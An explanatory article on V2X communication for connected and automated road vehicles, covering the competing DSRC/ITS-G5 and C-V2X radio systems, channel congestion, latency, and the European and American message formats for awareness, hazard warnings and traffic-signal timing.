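# Common Communication Standards for Vehicles and Other Road Users in Automated Traffic

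## What V2X communication is and why it needs common standards

Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication is the exchange of data between a vehicle and other vehicles, traffic signals, cyclists, pedestrians, and remote computer networks. Much of it consists of short radio messages that a device repeats up to ten times a second.

An automated car is about to turn left at a junction where the traffic signal will change in four seconds. A van with a human driver faces it, also waiting to turn left, and hides a cyclist who is riding straight through the junction on the van's far side. The signal, the van, the cyclist and the car each have information that another lacks. The signal's controller has the exact time left on green, which determines whether the car can finish its turn. The van's systems measure its position, speed and heading, and if it has a side camera, they may also have detected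 the cyclist. A phone or a small radio on the bicycle could broadcast her position. The car has computed a path through the junction that the van's driver can only guess. Without a radio link, the car has to edge forward until its sensors can see past the van.

Engineers classify these links by what the vehicle is communicating with. A link between a van and a car is V2V (vehicle-to-vehicle), one between a traffic signal and a car is V2I (vehicle-to-infrastructure), and one between a bicycle and a car is V2P (vehicle-to-pedestrian, a label that also covers cyclists). V2N (vehicle-to-network) links run through a mobile network, usually to a server. The FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024), an order from the American radio regulator, treats V2V, V2I and V2P as direct communication, meaning that messages go from device to device on frequencies around 5.9 GHz, without a cell tower.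 V2N is network communication and uses a mobile operator's frequencies. Network messages can cross a country, but they fail where there is no mobile coverage. Direct messages reach only a few hundred meters and need neither coverage nor a subscription.

5GAA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the industry association that promotes C-V2X (cellular V2X), uses the term for both direct and network links. The name often causes confusion because it suggests only network links. A car advertised with "C-V2X" may not have a radio that can communicate directly with nearby vehicles.

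In European Union law, the services built on V2X are called cooperative intelligent transport systems (C-ITS), as the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *The ITS Directive brings legal certainty and security to C-ITS* notes. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2661* (2023) defines C-ITS as systems whose users exchange "secured and trusted messages, without any prior knowledge of each other". Most of the case for common standards follows from this lack of prior knowledge.

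An on-board unit is the V2X device in a vehicle. It transmits position, speed, heading and safety status and receives the same from others nearby, according to *On Board Unit*, a reference page from IEEE, the engineers' association that also wrote one of the radio standards. A roadside unit is the fixed equivalent, mounted on a signal pole or gantry. Pedestrians and cyclists would need a portable one.

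### Connected and automated are separate properties

The usual scale of automation comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering association revised with the International Organization for Standardization. At Level 0 the human drives. Level 1 (driver assistance) helps with either steering or speed and Level 2 (partial automation) with both, while the human still drives. From Level 3 (conditional automation) the system performs the whole driving task, though the person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system (high automation) does not need a person to take over within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds for which its developer designed it. A Level 5 system (full automation) can drive in any conditions a competent human driver could handle. An automated driving system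 (ADS) is a system at Level 3 or above. The levels describe features and not vehicles, as Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out, because a driver may have a feature switched off or be outside its domain.

This scale does not measure connection, and SAE excludes systems that only inform or warn the driver. A car can therefore be connected without being automated. Volkswagen has built around 2.3 million cars in Europe with direct V2X, including Golfs and Passats, according to eeNews Europe's *Car2X vehicle to everything technology aims to reduce crashes in Europe*, and people drive them. Automation without connection is just as common. In *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, a survey of about 400 publications, Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe how self-driving research has historically centered on vehicles that perceive and plan without help from other road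 users. They argue that such a vehicle can miss hidden hazards and misread what others intend, as in the junction example above. They also report that most tests of the cooperative alternative used simulation or recorded data, so the case for connecting automated cars still has limited evidence from real roads.

### What two strangers must have in common

The car and the van come from different makers, have never exchanged data before and will probably never meet again. They have perhaps two seconds to communicate. A phone and a headset can negotiate settings when their owner pairs them, but the car and the van cannot, so every choice about how they communicate has to be made years earlier, at the factory. The European Union's directive requires a C-ITS station to be able to exchange messages with all other stations, not only predefined ones.

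Network engineers traditionally divide communication into seven layers, from the physical signal up to the application. For road users, five broader layers are more useful, and they must also cover what the receiver does with the message.

Two V2X devices can communicate only if they use the same channel and the same way of coding bits into radio waves. The FCC's rules permit C-V2X on several channels between 5895 and 5925 MHz, some 10 MHz wide, some 20 and one 30. A van that transmits on 5895 to 5905 MHz and a car that listens on 5905 to 5925 MHz both obey the rules, but the car can't receive the van's messages. Devices on the same channel may also be incompatible. Autotalks, a maker of V2X chips, told the FCC that Releases 14, 15 and 16 of the mobile network specifications written by the 3GPP partnership cannot interoperate. For American equipment, SAE settled both the channel and the release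 in profiles, which are documents that fix the options a standard leaves open. The profiles prescribe Release 14 and the single channel from 5905 to 5925 MHz, as 5GAA's *FAQ 5.9 GHz* (2025) explains.

A receiver has to know a message's format to tell which bits encode speed and which encode heading. *A comprehensive overview of the protocols associated with Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Vogt, 2024) gives an example from public transport. Buses in Germany and several other European countries have long requested green lights over analog radio, using a message type called R09. The European standards body ETSI has since specified a new request message and a matching reply. A signal controller with software for only the new messages cannot read an R09 request, even though both formats request a green light. R09 also has no reply message, so an extra lamp at the signal informs the driver,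 which is of little use to a driverless bus. There are many formats, and Vogt counts 1,265 files from 16 organizations in one international database of documents on the subject.

**Meaning and quality of the data.** A correctly formatted message can still mislead. If a six-meter van at a junction reports the position of its front bumper, but a car's software reads the coordinates as the middle of the van, the car will place the van three meters too far forward, inside the junction. Warnings can also be misread. The European Union's directive lets the competent authorities decide when to issue one, and states that the same snowfall can trigger a warning in one region and none in the next. A car that takes the absence of a warning to mean a dry road would be wrong in the second region. Accuracy matters too, because a position with an error of ten meters cannot show which lane a vehicle is in,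 even if both sides agree on the format.

**Proof of authenticity.** Anyone with a suitable radio could broadcast messages from a van that doesn't exist, so the receiver needs evidence that a message comes from a genuine device. The directive sets out one trust model for all of Europe. Recognized authorities issue digital certificates to devices, and a central list, the European Certificate Trust List, names the root authorities at the top of each chain. If the van's certificate leads back to a root that is missing from the car's list, the car's software has to discard the message as it would a forgery, even if the message is readable and true.

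**Expected behavior.** Suppose the van announces a left turn in two seconds. Its maker intended this as a notice that the van will go and others should make room. The car's software reads it as a request, which has no effect until somebody accepts it, so both vehicles drive on. If the van's maker had intended a request and the car's software had read it as a notice, both would stand still. Either failure can happen when the four layers underneath work correctly. According to the directive, highly automated vehicles are expected to use communication to "orchestrate manoeuvres", and intentionally false information could steer vehicles into danger. A misunderstanding about who yields could have the same result without any attacker.

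Partial agreement helps little because communication requires every layer to match. If each of the five layers matched in 90% of encounters between strangers, independently of the others, all five would match in only 59% (0.9⁵). A carmaker can match all five across its own models and still produce cars that can't communicate with other makers' vehicles. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Saving Lives with Connectivity*, the American plan for deploying V2X, concludes that no one group can achieve "interoperable connectivity" on its own. Who should make these choices is disputed. The FCC declined to write any particular release into its rules, arguing that naming a standard would limit later improvements, and said only that it expects the industry to make all equipment interoperable.

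### The arithmetic of adoption

Common standards make a link possible, but whether two road users have one in a given encounter depends on how many carry the equipment. The penetration rate p is the share of vehicles with working, compatible V2X. In a random encounter between two vehicles, both have V2X with probability p × p = p², assuming one vehicle's equipment does not depend on the other's.

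| Share equipped (p) | Encounters in which both are equipped (p²) | Same share, split evenly between two incompatible systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| 4% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 30% | 9% | 4.5% |
| 70% | 49% | 24.5% |

The last column shows the effect of rival standards. If two systems each cover p/2 of the vehicles, and vehicles can communicate only with others on the same system, communication works in 2 × (p/2)² = p²/2 of encounters. That is half the share under a single standard, even though just as many vehicles have radios.

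Because the share of covered encounters is the square of the share of equipped vehicles, early adoption also adds little coverage. Raising the equipped share from 4% to 5% adds 0.09 percentage points of covered encounters, while raising it from 70% to 71% adds 1.41, about sixteen times as much for the same number of radios. An owner who already has V2X has somewhat better odds, but at 4% adoption still meets another equipped vehicle in only one of 25 encounters.

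The calculation rests on these assumptions:

1. Any vehicle is equally likely to meet any other.
2. All the equipment works and matches on all five layers.
3. The benefit requires V2X on both sides, and both sides are vehicles.

The first is false in practice, which means more encounters are covered than the table shows. Suppose half of all vehicles belong to a region where 8% have V2X, the other half belong to a region where none do, and nobody crosses the boundary. Overall, 4% of vehicles have V2X, but 0.32% of encounters are covered, twice the figure in the table. Truck fleets on a few motorways would be far more clustered than that.

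The failure of the third assumption matters more. A traffic signal with a roadside unit can reach every equipped vehicle that passes, so the relevant share at that junction is p (4%) rather than p² (0.16%). Over a whole road network, it is p times the share of junctions with a unit. If the van reports the cyclist that its camera has detected, the cyclist needs no equipment.

At a congress in April 2026, Juan Alamo, a safety engineer at Toyota, said Europe had 2.5 million C-ITS vehicles and around 3,000 roadside units, Traffic Technology Today reported. With a fleet of very roughly 250 million cars, p is about 1%, so two randomly chosen cars could exchange messages in about one encounter out of ten thousand. Volkswagen's 2.3 million cars would make up most of Alamo's total, though the two figures come from different sources and may not count the same thing. They suggest that a large part of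 Europe's cross-vehicle communication so far is between one group's cars, which is the easiest test of interoperability.

### From route guidance to rival systems

Work on V2X communication dates back to the 1970s, when the Electronic Route Guidance System in the United States and the CACS project in Japan tried to direct drivers using communication between cars and roadside equipment. Two larger programs, PROMETHEUS in Europe and PATH in California, followed in 1986. Engineers experimented with lasers and infrared light as well as radio.

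Radio became the main medium for V2X communication, and governments set spectrum aside for it. In 1999 the FCC reserved 75 MHz around 5.9 GHz for dedicated short-range communications (DSRC). IEEE 802.11p, the Wi-Fi standard underlying DSRC and its European counterpart, ITS-G5, was published in 2010. By the mid-2010s a few manufacturers had put such radios into production cars, while 3GPP was finishing a competing design based on mobile phone technology.

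Regulators in Europe and the United States then took different approaches. In 2019 the European Commission adopted detailed rules for C-ITS, but they never took effect because the European Parliament and the Council objected (European Commission, *Implementation of Directive 2010/40/EU*, 2026). In 2020 the FCC concluded that the services planned for DSRC had not materialized in two decades. It gave 45 of the 75 MHz to Wi-Fi and reserved the remaining 30 for C-V2X. American DSRC stations must shut down by mid-December 2026, two years after the final rules appeared in the Federal Register. In Europe, road authorities and carmakers published a first harmonized profile in September 2025, which starts with ITS-G5, a close relative of DSRC. The European Commission is still commissioning a study for new C-ITS specifications.

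China chose C-V2X, and its volume has shifted the world market toward that technology. ABI Research's *New Vehicle Shipments with V2X by Technology* (2025) puts the C-V2X share of on-board-unit shipments at 57% in 2022 and 82% in 2025, and attributes the rise to China overtaking Europe. The global share does not measure compatibility between vehicles on any particular road, since cars in Europe and China do not meet, but a manufacturer selling in both markets needs two designs.

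After five decades, the technology exists, but standards for it are agreed only regionally. One open question is how many crashes and how much delay common standards would prevent, given that their benefit starts near zero and automated cars are being developed to drive without the messages. Another is what legal role the standards could play, including whether a government could make them a condition for selling a car, and whether a court could count it against a manufacturer that its vehicle had no radio, or had one but did not act on the messages it received.

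## How the radio link works and why two systems compete

When the van at the junction broadcasts its position, its message occupies the radio channel for about half a millisecond. If another vehicle transmits during that time, a receiver in range of both may decode neither message. In a mobile network, a base station prevents this by assigning turns, but direct communication also has to work without one. Each radio therefore needs a rule for when to transmit. The Wi-Fi and mobile phone industries chose different rules and designed incompatible signals to suit them.

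### Listening first or reserving a slot

A radio built to IEEE 802.11p, the Wi-Fi standard underlying DSRC and ITS-G5, listens before it transmits. *Co-channel Coexistence* (Bazzi, Zanella and colleagues, 2020) gives typical settings for awareness messages, the frequent broadcasts of a sender's position, speed and heading. The radio checks that the channel stays quiet for 110 microseconds and then sends, using the channel's full 10 MHz. If the channel is busy, the radio waits for the other message to end, waits another 110 microseconds, and adds a random delay of up to 195 microseconds so that two waiting radios are unlikely to start together.

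The wait is usually very short, though on a crowded channel it has no upper limit. Receivers do not acknowledge broadcasts, as Naik, Choudhury and Park (2019) explain in *IEEE 802.11bd & 5G NR V2X*, so the sender cannot tell whether anyone received the message. Listening also fails when two senders are out of each other's range, because both find the channel quiet and transmit, and their messages collide at a car between them.

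LTE-V2X works more like a timetable. The radios synchronize their clocks, normally to satellite signals, and treat the channel as a grid of one-millisecond time slots, each divided by frequency into subchannels. Without help from a base station, a radio finds its place in the grid like this:

1. For one second it measures the power in every subchannel and decodes the control information that accompanies other vehicles' messages, which includes their reservations.
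2. It picks a place at random from the 20% of the grid that it expects to be least used.
3. It sends there at regular intervals, for example every 100 milliseconds, for a limited number of messages.
4. It then either keeps the place, with a probability of up to 80%, or picks a new one.

This puts an upper limit on the wait. LTE-V2X can also spread a message over a longer time with more error correction, which makes it more robust but lowers the data rate. But if the van and the car pick the same place in the grid, their messages can collide every time for several seconds. Neither vehicle then receives the other's messages, because a radio can't receive on a channel while transmitting on it.

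### What happens when both use one channel

802.11p and LTE-V2X radios cannot decode each other's messages. The carriers that make up the signal are 156.25 kHz apart in 802.11p and 15 kHz apart in LTE-V2X, so the basic unit of the signal lasts roughly nine times as long in LTE-V2X. The two systems also use different error-correcting codes, and an 802.11p receiver looks for a fixed opening pattern, the preamble, which LTE-V2X messages lack. Agreeing on message formats would not make the radios compatible.

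The noise also reduced the range of ITS-G5 in a simulation by Bazzi and colleagues. They modeled a six-lane highway with about 62 vehicles per kilometer, each sending a 350-byte message ten times a second. When every vehicle used ITS-G5, at least 90% of messages arrived over a range of more than 250 meters. When half of the vehicles used LTE-V2X on the same channel, that range fell to nearly 100 meters for ITS-G5, while LTE-V2X performed about as well as before. ITS-G5 radios wait when they detect LTE-V2X signals. LTE-V2X radios use the previous second to predict which slots will be busy, but ITS-G5 messages come at slightly irregular intervals and so do not return to the same slots. Two of the four authors worked for the chipmakers NXP and u-blox, and the simulation assumed a clear line of sight.

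The interference shrank when every simulated vehicle generated messages at exact 100-millisecond intervals. European rules instead trigger a message when a vehicle has moved more than four meters or has changed its speed or heading. *Performance Analysis of IEEE 802.11p Preamble Insertion in C-V2X Sidelink Signals* (2022) proposes another remedy, in which LTE-V2X radios start each signal with a stored copy of the 802.11p preamble. ITS-G5 radios would then detect these signals more reliably and wait, though they still could not read them. Both remedies require the two camps to agree, and neither lets the van and the car communicate.

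### The successors and their older relatives

IEEE required 802.11bd, the successor to 802.11p, to have at least one mode in which old and new radios can decode each other's messages. Naik and colleagues described one way to do this while the standard was still a draft. The new radio sends the message in the old format, then appends a copy in an improved format. An old radio reads the first part and treats the rest as a busy channel. A new radio combines the two copies and can decode weaker signals. The appended copies take up airtime, and the compatibility requirement ruled out some newer waveforms and antenna techniques. IEEE published 802.11bd in 2023. *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety* (Todisco, Andreani and colleagues, 2026) gives its peak data rate as 200 Mbit/s, compared with 27 Mbit/s for 802.11p.

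3GPP specified NR-V2X in 2020 and did not require it to be compatible with LTE-V2X. LTE-V2X only broadcasts. The main additions in NR-V2X are the ability to address one device or a chosen group, such as the trucks in a platoon (a closely spaced convoy), and a feedback channel on which the recipients can reply. If one truck fails to decode a braking message, the lead truck's radio sends it again. An LTE-V2X radio can also repeat messages, but it has no such feedback, so it wastes airtime if the first copy arrived. NR-V2X also lets a radio choose a new slot for each message. This suits irregular messages better than a recurring reservation, but Todisco and colleagues note that it is typically less reliable, because no earlier reservation protects the slot.

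| Radio | Published | How a device gets airtime | Possible recipients | Compatible with predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 802.11p | 2010 | Listens, then sends | All in range, or one device | (no predecessor) |
| 802.11bd | 2023 | Listens, then sends | All in range, or one device | Yes, in at least one mode |
| LTE-V2X | 2017 | Reserves a recurring slot | All in range | (no predecessor) |
| NR-V2X | 2020 | Reserves a recurring slot or picks one per message | All in range, a group, or one device | No |

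A car needs two radios to communicate with both generations of C-V2X. When 3GPP planned NR-V2X, it expected newer vehicles to have both and to use LTE-V2X for basic safety messages. If manufacturers fit only one, the split between rival systems recurs within C-V2X. Todisco and colleagues report that China and the United States are settling on C-V2X alone but that it is somewhat uncertain which generation they will use, although the American profiles currently specify LTE-V2X.

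### How quickly the channel fills up

At 6 Mbit/s, a common rate for awareness messages, a 350-byte message (2,800 bits) takes 0.47 milliseconds to send, or about 0.5 with the preamble. A vehicle that sends ten messages a second uses 5 milliseconds of every second, or 0.5% of the channel, so 200 vehicles within range of each other use all of it. If each message also needs a quiet gap of 110 microseconds, the limit drops to about 160 vehicles, and message collisions become a problem well before that. A busy six-lane highway with 40 vehicles per kilometer in each lane has 240 vehicles per kilometer.

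Vehicles in slow traffic, however, send messages less often. Under the four-meter rule, a car moving steadily at 10 km/h sends about one message a second, the minimum rate. This is one reason to be careful with simulations of invented traffic. *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data* (Arockiasamy and Vinel, 2026) instead uses drone recordings of more than 110,000 vehicles on German highways and about 8,000 at urban intersections, and simulates an ITS-G5 radio in every vehicle. The study found that awareness messages remain feasible at this scale and that synthetic traffic may overstate congestion. But the highway recordings cover only about 420 meters of road, and radios can interfere over longer distances, so the simulation leaves out vehicles beyond both ends that would use the same channel.

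Congestion control slows senders down before the channel is full. Each radio measures the channel busy ratio, the fraction of time in which it detects transmissions. ETSI first specified a reactive method, which uses a table to set longer minimum intervals between messages at higher ranges of the busy ratio. It later added an adaptive method because several studies had found that its underlying algorithm performed better, as *Strengths and Weaknesses of the ETSI Adaptive DCC Algorithm* (2024) recounts. The adaptive method's default target is a busy ratio of 68%, according to *Congestion Control in the Cellular-V2X Sidelink* (2021). Every 200 milliseconds, each radio adjusts its permitted share of airtime based on the gap between the measured ratio and the target, as *Quality over Quantity* (2026) describes.

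As more vehicles share the channel, each sends less often, so the data others receive is older. If 200 vehicles share 68% of the channel equally, each can send about 6.8 messages a second, and 400 vehicles can send 3.4 each. At 3.4 messages a second, a car doing 130 km/h travels almost 11 meters between updates, against 3.6 meters at the full rate, and one lost message doubles the gap. *Experimental Evaluation of the ETSI DCC Adaptive Approach and Related Algorithms* (2024) explains that the awareness service adapts how often it generates messages, while the hazard warning service generates them regardless of congestion.

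The congestion control limits may be stricter than some situations need. *Age of Information Under DCC Rate Constraints for V2I Broadcast* (2026) models a roadside unit designed to keep its data as fresh as possible. Even with 120 vehicles, fewer than 2% of messages collided, so sending at the maximum rate would have kept the data freshest, and only congestion control prevented this. But a rule for a shared channel also has to work when every device would benefit from sending more. Extra spectrum would ease the problem, but little is available. *Communication Technologies for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) puts China's allocation for direct LTE-V2X at 20 MHz, even less than the 30 MHz in the United States.

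### Direct and network communication

A network message from the van to the car travels to a base station, through the operator's network to a server, and back through a base station. *Direct-V2X Support with 5G Network-based Communications* (Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues, 2023) models the delay on this path for vehicles that coordinate a lane change on a three-lane highway. For highly automated vehicles, 3GPP requires that 99.99% of messages arrive within 10 milliseconds.

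Meeting that percentage took at least 51 milliseconds with the server in a distant data center, even in light traffic. With the server at the edge of the operator's network, it took 4 to 6 milliseconds in light traffic but more than 30 in the heaviest. More radio bandwidth helped, but even 50 MHz was not enough at the highest load.

These figures assume that both vehicles use the same operator. If the van and the car use different operators that exchange traffic at a remote internet hub, the delay exceeds 100 milliseconds even with edge servers. Local links between the operators remove almost all of this extra delay, but competing companies have to agree to build them. Four of the eight authors worked for Toyota, while Spanish and European public grants supported the work.

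In *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), Cauchi, Solida and colleagues drove a car through Modena at about 30 km/h while it sent the same video packets over ITS-G5 and 5G. The average delay was about 2 to 3 milliseconds over ITS-G5 and about 18 to 20 over 5G, and 96.7% of packets arrived first over ITS-G5. On the roads that roadside units covered, almost every ITS-G5 packet arrived, except at some junctions where buildings blocked the signal. 5G reached the whole route, but delivery often dropped to around 90% in dense streets, and the connection was intermittent in the south of the test area. Only one car sent video, so the result does not show how ITS-G5 would perform on a channel shared by hundreds of cars.

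For awareness messages, the difference in average delay matters less than the interval between messages. At 50 km/h, a car moves 4 centimeters in 3 milliseconds and 28 centimeters in 20, but 1.4 meters in the 100 milliseconds between two messages. The rare long delays and the gaps in coverage are stronger reasons not to rely on the network alone. Network communication also depends on where the operator puts servers and how much capacity it provides.

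Hybrid designs combine direct radio with the mobile network. Cauchi and colleagues propose 5G as the basic connection everywhere, with ITS-G5 at critical junctions. In their trial, the car sent every packet over both, and when several roadside units forwarded the same packet, a computer at the network's edge compared checksums and discarded the extra copies. Lucas-Estañ and colleagues suggest moving some messages to the network when the direct channel is congested. They also point out that a network can connect vehicles with different radios, as it already does for phones. A server could pass the van's ITS-G5 data to a car whose only direct radio is LTE-V2X, provided both vehicles also have a mobile connection and the server can interpret both vehicles' messages. This would be slower than direct communication and would fail without coverage, but cars already on the road would not need replacement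 radios.

### How much better is one radio than the other?

*Connected and Automated Vehicles Investment and Smart Infrastructure in Tennessee Part 3* (2023) reports a field comparison of DSRC and C-V2X on an urban test corridor in Chattanooga. Vehicles received traffic-signal messages at up to 427 meters with DSRC and up to 514 meters with C-V2X. DSRC also lost more messages, and obstacles reduced its range much more. In the junction example, the effect of obstacles matters more than the maximum range because the van and the surrounding buildings hide the cyclist. That favors C-V2X, but one corridor in one city is limited evidence, and antennas and their placement can change such results considerably.

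Some evidence comes from interested parties. Todisco and colleagues note that the industry association 5GAA has strongly promoted C-V2X over the past decade through white papers and field tests. A fair comparison would need to use the same antennas, transmit power and number of other senders for both systems, and test both regular and irregular messages.

Tests of single systems don't show which kind of direct radio is better. *VALISENS* (2025) reports one-way delays averaging 3 milliseconds, with a maximum of 5, at a test bed in Dresden, and a range of more than a kilometer with a clear line of sight. In a stationary test, *Measurement-Based Performance Evaluation of SmartRSUs with Heterogeneous Antenna Architectures for V2X Communications* (2026) found average delays of about 4 milliseconds with the simplest way of coding bits into the signal and about 1 millisecond with a denser one. Denser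 coding sends a message faster but needs a stronger signal, so a setting that works best at short range can lose messages farther away.

On this evidence, using only the weaker radio would do less harm than mixing the two. C-V2X reached 20% farther in Chattanooga, whereas sharing a channel cut the range of ITS-G5 by more than half in the simulation by Bazzi and colleagues. Vehicles with different radios also could not communicate directly. The choice has still remained contested, partly because suppliers and carmakers had already invested in one system or the other.

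### What 6G is supposed to add

In *6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility*, Boban, Bazzi and colleagues (2026) argue that today's standards are not sufficient for high-precision sharing of sensor data or for the most demanding cooperative driving. They expect 6G to offer wider frequency bands, radio signals that also detect objects as radar does, and AI that predicts when a connection will worsen. The lead author works for Huawei, which sells mobile network equipment. Much of this is still at the research stage, and 3GPP has only recently approved a study of 6G radio access.

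*Exploiting Repetitions and Interference Cancellation for the 6G-V2X Sidelink Autonomous Mode* (2026) examines a way to deal with the collisions described above. Radios send each message more than once, and receivers subtract the signals they have already decoded to recover others that overlapped with them. Such methods could let more vehicles share a channel, but only newly equipped vehicles would have them. LTE-V2X and NR-V2X appeared three years apart, while a car can stay in use for fifteen years or more. Unless the designers of 6G require compatibility with older radios, as IEEE did for 802.11bd, cars bought today will need a second radio or a network connection to exchange messages with cars that have only a 6G radio.

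## Messages that announce position, hazards and traffic signals

European and American V2X messages normally use a compact encoding that omits field names to save airtime, so a receiver needs the published definitions to read them. The basic definitions cover awareness messages, event warnings, and traffic signal messages.

### One awareness message, field by field

ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Facilities Layer; Cooperative Awareness Service; Release 2* (2026) defines the European cooperative awareness message (CAM). SAE International's *V2X Communications Message Set Dictionary* (2024) defines its American counterpart, the basic safety message (BSM).

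Both formats give position as latitude and longitude in steps of a tenth of a microdegree, or about one centimeter. Satellite receivers are rarely that accurate, so another field gives the likely error. The recipient uses the van's position, heading and size to work out the rectangle it occupied on the road, and its speed to estimate where that rectangle is now. This estimate also depends on when the van was at the stated position, so the time stamp in a vehicle's CAM gives the time when the position was measured, not when the message was sent.

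| Field | CAM (Europe) | BSM (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Station ID and type | Temporary ID |
| Message counter | None | In every message |
| Time | Milliseconds, restarting every 65.5 seconds | Milliseconds within the current minute |
| Position | Center of the vehicle's front edge | Center of the vehicle |
| Position accuracy | Ellipse at 95% confidence | Ellipse, typically at one standard deviation |
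| Speed and heading | Each with a confidence value | No confidence values |
| Size | Length and width | Length and width |
| Brakes | Optional | Wheel brakes, anti-lock, traction and stability control in every message |

Every CAM contains the fast-changing data. Vehicles add slower-changing data, such as the state of the exterior lights, at most once every 500 milliseconds, and their height and wiper status at most once every 10 seconds. Ambulances, buses and road-work vehicles also add data about their roles. Release 2, the current generation of the standard, has an optional field for a predicted path, from which the car at the junction could learn that the van is about to turn left. However, ETSI does not define when a prediction is good enough to send. A receiver built to the previous generation, ETSI's *Specification of Cooperative Awareness Basic Service* (2019), can still decode a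 Release 2 message but uses only the older fields.

### When a vehicle sends an awareness message

A vehicle typically sends ten BSMs a second unless congestion control lowers the rate. SAE International's *On-Board System Requirements for V2V Safety Communications* (2020) contains the performance requirements for sending BSMs. The American dictionary is a separate document and does not set the rate.

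The rate of CAMs depends on how the vehicle moves. Its software checks at least every 100 milliseconds whether any of these has happened since the last message:

- The position has changed by more than 4 meters.
- The heading has changed by more than 4 degrees.
- The speed has changed by more than 0.5 m/s.

If so, it generates a new message. The rate never exceeds ten a second, and a vehicle that stands still sends one a second.

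At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a vehicle covers 4 meters in 4 / 13.9 = 0.29 seconds. Software that checks every 100 milliseconds therefore sends a message at every third check, or 3.3 messages a second, a third of the usual American rate. If the driver brakes at 6 m/s², the speed changes by 0.6 m/s between checks and the rate rises to ten messages a second. A car turning through the junction at 25 degrees a second sends five. The rule saves airtime while a vehicle moves steadily, because receivers can extrapolate steady motion well, and uses more when extrapolation would be inaccurate.

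When a change in movement makes a vehicle send messages more often, it normally keeps the shorter interval for three more messages before returning to one a second. So if the vehicle stops and one message is lost in transmission, the next one follows quickly.

Makers can still choose how often their software checks whether the vehicle has moved 4 meters. At 130 km/h, a vehicle covers that distance in 0.11 seconds. If the software checks every 100 milliseconds, the vehicle is just short of the threshold at the first check, so the software sends a message at the second, or five times a second. Software that checks every 10 milliseconds sends about eight messages a second, and both comply.

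### What a translator can preserve

European and American cars do not share roads, so a translator between the two formats would mainly help a carmaker that wants to use the same driving software in both markets. Speed, heading and size can be translated with only harmless rounding. To convert the position of a six-meter van, the translator has to move the European reference point three meters back to get the American one. Time stamps also differ by five seconds, because the European ones count the leap seconds added since 2004 and the American ones follow UTC.

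Accuracy is harder to convert. If position errors follow a normal distribution, the axes of a 95% ellipse are 2.45 times as long as those of a one-standard-deviation ellipse. Reflected satellite signals in city streets often produce errors that do not follow that distribution, which makes the converted figure wrong by an unknown amount.

Translating between CAMs and BSMs loses some information. The core of a BSM has no fields for a CAM's confidence values for speed and heading, and a translator converting a BSM to a CAM has to mark those values as unavailable. The mandatory part of a CAM has no equivalent for the BSM's detailed brake status. A translator also can't recover measurements that the sender never transmitted, so it has to extrapolate to produce ten BSMs a second from three CAMs a second. It would also have to sign the new message itself, since the sender's digital signature covers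 only the original.

China has a third message set. AUTOSAR, a partnership that standardizes automotive software, covers it in the *Specification of Chinese Vehicle-2-X Message* (2022). Successive versions of one set may also be incompatible. An edition of SAE International's dictionary between the 2020 and 2024 versions lost compatibility with the 2020 version, and SAE restored it in the 2024 revision.

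### Warnings about events

An awareness message describes only its sender. For a patch of black ice, Europe uses the DENM (decentralized environmental notification message). ETSI specifies how such a warning starts, spreads and ends:

1. An application in a car detects the ice, for example because the wheels slip, and triggers a new DENM. The message contains an identifier, the type of event, its position and the time of detection.
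2. The application sets a destination area, where devices should receive the warning, and an awareness area, where the information may be relevant. A car on a parallel road may receive the warning and ignore it.
3. The car can repeat the warning at a set interval for vehicles that arrive later. Other devices may forward it beyond direct radio range, which the rules for CAMs forbid.
4. If the situation changes, the same car can send an update.
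5. The warning ends when its validity expires or when the car cancels it. Another vehicle that finds the ice gone can send a negation, which ends a warning that it did not start.

This works well for an event tied to the sender, such as its own emergency braking. A car that detects black ice, however, soon drives out of range. Roadside units or other vehicles can keep sending the warning, but this is optional. If three cars detect the same ice, they may also send three warnings with different identifiers, and the receiver must work out that they describe one hazard. Cancelling one warning leaves the other two active. The validity period is also a compromise, since a short one can expire while the road is still icy and a long one produces warnings about ice that has melted.

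The American message set has no single equivalent of the DENM. A vehicle can signal a sudden event with flags in the optional part of a BSM, while roadside units can send alerts or traveler information messages. The start time of a traveler information message has a resolution of one minute, which is adequate for road works but too coarse for hard braking. A translator would have to choose the right American message for each type of DENM.

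### Signal timing and junction maps

At a junction, a roadside unit broadcasts two messages that are meant for use together. The MAP message describes the layout: the center line of each lane, the stop lines, and which lanes connect. The SPaT (signal phase and timing) message gives the current state of the signals and when it may change. The car that wants to turn left combines them as follows:

1. It matches its own position to a lane in the MAP message.
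2. It finds the connection from that lane to the road it wants to enter.
3. It reads the number of the signal group that controls this connection.
4. It looks up this number in the SPaT message and reads the state and timing.

Many signals adapt to traffic, so the controller cannot predict exactly when a phase will end. In an example from SAE International, a phase lasts between 15 and 25 seconds. The controller may announce that the phase will end in 15 seconds, then keep postponing the end, by up to 10 seconds in total, while traffic keeps arriving. The announced time is therefore generally the earliest the phase can end, unless the controller interrupts it, for example for an ambulance.

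A turning car needs to know the minimum time before the signal changes. If at least four seconds of green remain and the turn takes three, the car can finish. The minimum is less useful to a car approaching a red light, because the red may last longer and a car that timed its arrival to the minimum could still have to stop. SPaT messages can also include the most likely and latest times of a change, which are more useful for choosing a speed.

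A camera shows only the present color of the lamp. The car also has to work out which lamp applies to its lane, and a truck may block the view. Cameras are less reliable in poor light, in bad weather and at a distance, according to the survey *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Signal messages specify which signal applies to each lane. They can also give the length of the queue, the free space beyond the junction, and whether detectors have found pedestrians or cyclists in the car's path. The camera remains valuable as a check. If it shows red while the message indicates green, a cautious design would treat the signal as red.

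The lane map is essential for this kind of driving. The American dictionary also contains a simpler signal message for South Korea that works without a map, but according to the dictionary, this message may not be suitable for precise control of autonomous vehicles.

Signal messages are easier to translate between the European and American standards than awareness messages, because ETSI uses the same data structures as SAE for signal messages. Iteris' reference page *SAE J2735 DSRC Message Set* therefore also lists the American dictionary under European signal-control messages.

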